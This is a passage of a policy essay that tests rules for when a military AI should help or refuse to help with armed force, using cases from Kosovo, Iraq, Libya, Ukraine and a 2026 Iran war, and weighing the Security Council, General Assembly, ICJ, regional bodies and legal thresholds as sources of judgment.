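The table tests the third premise on the wars described so far. "Undetermined" means competent readers could apply the rule and reach either answer. Under the authorization-or-self-defence rule, the AI screens each claim with the combined check suggested earlier, which depends mostly on who struck first.

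| Operation | Authorization-only | Authorization-or-self-defence | Condemnation | Prevailing legal view | Main dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO in Kosovo, 1999 | Refuse | Refuse | Help | Unlawful | Belgium's claim of a right of humanitarian intervention |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Undetermined | Undetermined | Help | Unlawful | American and British governments |
| Libya, defence of Benghazi, 2011 | Help | Help | Help | Lawful | Little |
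| Libya, later strikes, 2011 | Undetermined | Undetermined | Help | Disputed | Not applicable |
| Ukraine defending itself, from 2022 | Refuse | Help | Help | Lawful | Russia |
| Russia in Ukraine, from 2022 | Refuse | Refuse | Help | Unlawful | Russia |
| United States and Israel against Iran, 2026 | Refuse | Refuse | Help | Unlawful | Both governments and some scholars |
| Iran's response against Israel, 2026 | Refuse | Help | Help | Lawful in principle, if necessary and proportionate | Israel and the United States |
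| Iran against the Gulf states and Jordan, 2026 | Refuse | Undetermined | Help, then refuse from 11 March | Unlawful | Iran, and scholars who treat the bases there as American |

The premise is false for the condemnation rule. Under that rule, the AI helps with every operation that most lawyers consider unlawful, except Iran's attacks on its Arab neighbours after the first eleven days.

The authorization-only rule is better at preventing the AI from helping aggressors, with Iraq the only doubtful case. But it also prevents the AI from helping Ukraine, or helping Iran respond to an attack on Iranian territory.

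The authorization-or-self-defence rule has the best results, but little of its success is due to the Council. In both wars since 2022, the AI reaches its answers by working out who attacked whom, which no resolution states. The conditions it uses were also written with those wars in mind, so they could be expected to work there, and the next war would be a better test of them.

Libya doesn't support the premise as much as it seems to either. Lawyers accept the defence of Benghazi as lawful because the Council authorized it, so the rule and the legal view agree almost by definition. The Council's permission is a good sign that force is lawful, if the operation stays within its mandate. But the premise depends on whether the lack of permission is also a good sign that force is unlawful, and the Ukrainian case shows that it isn't.

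A failure to condemn force also does not show that members thought it lawful. France criticised the legality of the American and Israeli strikes but abstained on the Russian draft of 11 March, which would have urged everyone to stop. Its representative objected that the draft left out Iran's responsibility for the escalation, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2817 (2026) Condemning Iran’s ‘Egregious Attacks’ against Neighbours* (2026). France's vote did not follow from its view of the law, and there is no reason to think France was unusual. Graham's manual also concludes that the Council has not applied the Charter's provisions on force consistently.

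It is unclear whether the self-defence exception covers Iran's attacks on its neighbours, because the answer depends on facts about the American bases there. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic thinks it was neither necessary nor proportionate for Iran to hit the bases, largely because American forces had not used them to attack it. Anthony (2026), in *Attacking Foreign Bases in Self-Defence*, replies that such a base is partly an extension of the United States, since the host has given up some control over it. A middle position, in Opinio Juris, is that Iran has a strong argument if the United States launches attacks from the base. To apply that test, an Iranian AI would need to know where particular aircraft had taken off, which the United States would be unlikely to disclose. These arguments concern attacks on bases, so none of them would justify an attack on a hotel.

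### How much the table proves

The column on the prevailing legal view depends on who is asked. More than a hundred international lawyers signed a letter in April 2026 calling the start of the campaign against Iran "a clear violation" of the Charter, as quoted by Common Dreams (2026). Signatories of such letters are self-selected, but the Just Security report of a broad consensus comes from writers who have some sympathy for Israel's position and had defended its June 2025 attack as part of an ongoing war.

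Governments were much less critical than lawyers. Canada and Australia supported the operation within hours, and some of the states that condemned it had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine when it happened. This difference matters because customary law comes from what states do and accept as law. If enough governments kept accepting such attacks as lawful, the lawyers' view could eventually become outdated. So far, though, most of the supportive statements have been about politics, and Belgium's minister conceded the legal point.

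The table's nine rows also come from only five crises, chosen because people argue about them, so a success rate calculated from them would be meaningless. Graham mentions more than thirty major armed conflicts since 1945 and countless smaller uses of force. In a random sample of the Council's authorizations, most cases would be mandates that hardly anyone disputes, and the authorization-only rule would look excellent. The rule would look much worse in a random sample of all uses of force, which would include many border clashes on which the Council adopted nothing. In each of those, the rule would bar the AI from helping the defender.

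### What each mistake costs

An AI can err by refusing to help with justified force or by helping with unjustified force. Suppose *p* is the chance that the force is justified, *R* is the harm from wrongly refusing, and *H* is the harm from wrongly helping. Helping then has the lower expected harm when *p* × *R* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *H* / (*H* + *R*).

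If wrongly refusing to shoot down a missile over a city is 99 times as bad as wrongly shooting one down, the AI should help whenever the chance that the interception is justified exceeds 1%. If wrongly helping to seize a neighbouring country's province is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing, the chance has to exceed 90%. These figures are invented, but they show why a single standard for every task is a bad idea. Relying on the Council's vote would mean using a single standard, because the vote is the same whether an officer asks for an interception or an invasion plan.

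The best support for the fourth premise is that people can correct a mistaken refusal more easily than a mistaken use of force. A government whose AI refuses to help can still look for allies, seek a resolution or negotiate. Nobody could undo the invasion of Iraq once it turned out that the country had no weapons of mass destruction.

If human staff can do the work an AI refuses, a wrong refusal does little harm, as is commonly argued. But a wrong decision to help also does little harm, since the staff would have done that work anyway. *R* and *H* shrink together, so the threshold stays the same. A designer can't claim both that the restraint will prevent bad wars and that it will never hinder a good one.

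The strongest objection concerns states that fear for their existence. In Just Security's description of Israel's position, Iran's leaders had called for its destruction for decades while building up missiles and a nuclear programme, and the Council had not removed the threat. The law still required Israel to wait until an attack was imminent or under way. Some states in this situation may claim a right of self-preservation that ordinary legal rules cannot take away. If the fear is justified, waiting could do more harm than almost any mistaken war.

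Iran could make the same claim. Anthony cites Kostas Kalevras, who asks what a proportionate response by Iran would be when the United States and Israel have threatened its existence. An exception for existential threats would probably lead the AIs on both sides to help, each relying on its own government's claim.

The fourth premise is plausible for an offensive that a government plans over several weeks, when it has time to ask the Council and a mistake would do huge harm. It is false for a country under attack, because a wrong refusal can cause it to lose the war. Whether the Council's mistakes are also less harmful than those of other judges depends on who those judges are.

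### The General Assembly

The Assembly has no veto, and since 1950 it has had a procedure for acting when the Council is deadlocked. It adopted resolution 377 ("Uniting for Peace") that November because the Soviet Union had ended its boycott of the Council in August and could block further action on Korea. If a permanent member's veto keeps the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression, the Assembly can take up the matter at once. It can recommend collective measures, including armed force in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Any nine members of the Council, or a majority of UN members, can call an emergency special session on 24 hours' notice.

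The Council used this procedure after Russia vetoed the draft on Ukraine in February 2022. On 2 March, at its eleventh emergency special session, the Assembly adopted resolution ES-11/1, which deplored "the aggression by the Russian Federation against Ukraine" as a violation of Article 2(4) and demanded an unconditional withdrawal. O'Connell gives the vote as 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions and 12 states absent. If the condemnation rule had counted Assembly resolutions, an AI following it would have stopped helping Russia on the seventh day of the war.

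The Assembly also deplored the American invasions of Grenada in 1983, by 108 votes to 9, and Panama in 1989, by 75 votes to 20. It voted eight days after the first invasion began and nine days after the second. The United States had vetoed the Council's draft resolutions on both. The Assembly is clearly better than the Council at judging permanent members.

The General Assembly has weaknesses too. Somebody has to bring a matter to a vote, and the Assembly never voted on the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 or the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Since 2022 it has automatically held a debate after each veto, but a debate doesn't produce a collective judgment. When it discussed the vetoed Hormuz draft on 16 April 2026, members disagreed about whether the text would have eased the crisis or made it worse, according to Anews' *UN General Assembly debates Strait of Hormuz closure* (2026).

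The size of a majority also doesn't measure illegality. In December 2023, 153 states voted for a ceasefire in Gaza, twelve more than had blamed Russia for aggression against Ukraine, although a call for a ceasefire is a much weaker statement about the law. So the AI would have to look for a resolution that names the deploying government as the violator. More than a quarter of UN members didn't support even the Ukraine resolution, so a designer shouldn't require near-unanimity.

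The General Assembly can only recommend force, so it is more useful for deciding when an AI should stop assisting than for authorizing it to start.

### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice gives reasons for its decisions, and no state can veto them. It can also move faster than its reputation suggests. *Allegations of Genocide* (2022) records that Ukraine filed its case on 26 February 2022. The Court held a hearing on 7 March, which Russia did not attend, and issued its order on 16 March.

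The International Court of Justice voted thirteen to two to order Russia to "immediately suspend the military operations" it had begun on 24 February. The order was binding, according to the Court's *The Court indicates provisional measures* (2022). The Peace Palace Library's *Allegations of Genocide Case (Ukraine v. Russian Federation)* lists the dissenters as Kirill Gevorgian and Xue Hanqin, the Russian and Chinese judges. An AI that consulted the Court would have stopped helping Russia twenty days into the invasion, whereas the Council never ordered a halt.

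But the Court can hear a case only if both states have consented, and Russia had never consented to a case about the ban on force. Ukraine needed a treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction, so it relied on the Genocide Convention. It argued that Russia had falsely accused it of genocide and had no right to use force on that basis. Ukraine could use the convention only because the Soviet Union and Soviet Ukraine had both withdrawn their objections in 1989 to the Court's role under it.

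*Allegations of Genocide*, a later commentary on the case, calls this practice "shoehorning". The attempt failed in February 2024, when the International Court of Justice (2024) found that it had no jurisdiction over the claim that Russia's use of force violated the convention. It kept only the question of whether Ukraine had committed genocide. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *International Court of Justice rules that Russia must answer* nevertheless says that the order of 2022 remains in force. If so, an AI consulting the Court would still be obeying an order to stop the war, even though the Court has said it can't decide in that case whether the war is legal. Russia's human commanders have ignored the order from the start (Newsday's *The UN's top court says it has jurisdiction in part* (2024)).

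Other governments are even harder to bring before the International Court of Justice. In April 1999, Yugoslavia sued ten NATO states over their bombing campaign. The Court refused to order a halt and eventually dismissed all ten cases for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on whether the war was lawful. The United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction after Nicaragua sued it. It accepts cases under the Genocide Convention only with its specific consent, so in 2026 Iran could not have followed Ukraine's example of suing under that convention. A rule that depends on the Court would restrain mainly the governments that have agreed to appear before it.

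### Regional bodies and panels of experts

A regional organisation knows the parties better than the Council does, but it is often on one side of the conflict. NATO would have approved its own war over Kosovo, and the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States asked the United States to invade Grenada. The Arab League condemned Iran's attacks in 2026, and all seven countries that resolution 2817 listed as victims were League members.

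The African Union is a better example, because it condemned both the American and Israeli attack and Iran's response, according to Just Security. It was further removed from this war than the Arab League was. A designer might therefore count only organisations that none of the parties belongs to, though such an organisation would have little duty to say anything.

Under Article 53 of the Charter, regional organisations also need the Council's authorization for enforcement action, though the Council has sometimes approved such action only afterwards. An AI could treat a regional body's approval as evidence that a cause has support, but not as a substitute for the Council's authorization.

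The fastest outside verdict on the Iran war came from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who condemned the American and Israeli strikes at the Council on the day they began, as The Times of Israel reports. But he has no power to decide whether a war is lawful, and each permanent member can veto a candidate for his job. If his statements could switch off an army's software, the permanent members would choose his successors with that in mind.

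An independent panel of lawyers would answer the legal question directly, without a veto, and give reasons that others could criticise. The group behind Graham's manual worked in a similar way. Its members wrote papers, argued over draft rules for days at a time, took comments from government experts, and marked the rare points on which they could not agree. But they took six years to restate general rules, partly because of the pandemic, and they did not have to establish the facts of a particular attack. The twelve experts came from seven European countries, Canada, Israel and the United States. None came from Africa, Latin America, Russia or China, and China would not accept that group's opinion on Taiwan.

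A standing panel with broader membership could work much faster because it could start while troops were still gathering. It might have an opinion ready on the first day, which neither the Assembly nor the Court has managed. But it would still have to judge secret intelligence it couldn't see, and somebody would have to appoint its members. If the defence ministry appointed them, the AI would again be relying on its own government, though through a panel with better credentials.

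### Refusing only manifest violations

A designer could instead accept that the law is often unclear and have the AI refuse only in obvious cases. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, uses a similar threshold. Under Article 8 *bis*, which its members added in 2010, leaders commit the crime of aggression only if their state's act is a "manifest violation" of the Charter by its "character, gravity and scale". The members agreed that none of these components is enough by itself. Gravity and scale exclude minor incidents, and character can exclude cases in which the law itself is debatable.

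The threshold would work here only as a test for the AI to apply, because the court can't prosecute nationals of non-member states for aggression without a referral from the Council. Russia, the United States, Israel and Iran are not members of the court.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a manifest violation of the UN Charter on any sensible reading. Kosovo probably is not, because NATO's humanitarian purpose makes its character debatable, whatever the scale of the bombing. Iraq is harder to classify. Goldsmith thought there was a reasonable legal case for the invasion, but O'Connell ranks the attempt to justify it with resolutions adopted to defend Kuwait among the weakest American arguments for force. The strikes on Iran were certainly grave and large. Most lawyers thought them unlawful, but Just Security finds "some vestige of legality" in the way the strikes' defenders used the language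 of self-defence.

This test would rarely stop an AI from helping a genuine defender, and the AI could apply it in the first hour without waiting for a vote. But the AI would also help with most unlawful wars for which a competent lawyer had made a case. A government would then want to make its legal position look arguable, which is much easier than making it correct. To resist this, the AI would have to start from facts, such as whether anybody had attacked the country, and give little weight to the existence of a legal memo. It would also be relying on its own judgment, which lacks the Council's legal authority and public record.

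### Combining the tests

The Council's permission is better evidence than its silence, so a sensible rule would treat authorization as sufficient but not necessary. The AI helps if the Council has authorized the operation and the request is within the mandate. If the Council hasn't authorized it, the AI applies a second test. The combinations below use different second tests.

| Combination | When there is no authorization | What it still leaves to judgment |
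|---|---|---|
| Manifest backstop | Refuse only manifest violations | What counts as manifest; whether a humanitarian or pre-emptive claim is genuine |
| Self-defence with an outside stop | Help only with checked self-defence, and stop if the Council, the Assembly or the Court orders this government to stop | Imminent attacks; bases in third countries; whether an order covers the operation |
| Sorting by task | Always help to intercept incoming fire; help to hit the weapons that are firing if the self-defence claim passes the check; refuse the rest | Which tasks are defensive; how far from the attack a response may go |

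All of them still require the AI to read the mandate, so the disputes over Iraq and Libya would remain.

The manifest backstop suits a government that worries most about its AI refusing at the wrong moment. An AI following it would have helped Ukraine and refused to help Russia, and it would have helped NATO in Kosovo. It might also have helped to invade Iraq, which is a serious weakness in a rule meant to restrain unlawful war.

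A self-defence test with an outside stop gives better results on the cases in the table. The AI refuses from the start to help Russia or the American and Israeli campaign, because Russia struck first, as did the United States and Israel. The outside stop also settles the case of Iran's attacks on the Gulf states from 11 March. The stop can still give the wrong result if a majority blames the wrong side.

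Sorting by task comes closest to giving each task its own threshold. It would be too strict for Ukraine, because the AI would refuse to plan strikes on the Russian factories that supply the missiles, even if those strikes were necessary and proportionate to Ukraine's defence. A designer could relax the rule for a long war, but somebody would have to decide when the war had become long enough.

Britain tried something similar with human forces in 2026. It stayed out of the offensive against Iran but sent aircraft to shoot down drones and missiles aimed at countries outside the conflict, which is lawful according to another analysis at Just Security. It also allowed the United States to use British bases for what it called "collective self-defence of the region". The same tanker aircraft can refuel an interceptor and a bomber on the same day, so an AI scheduling fuel at one of those bases would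 have had to work out which American flights were defending the Gulf and which were continuing the campaign Britain had refused to join.
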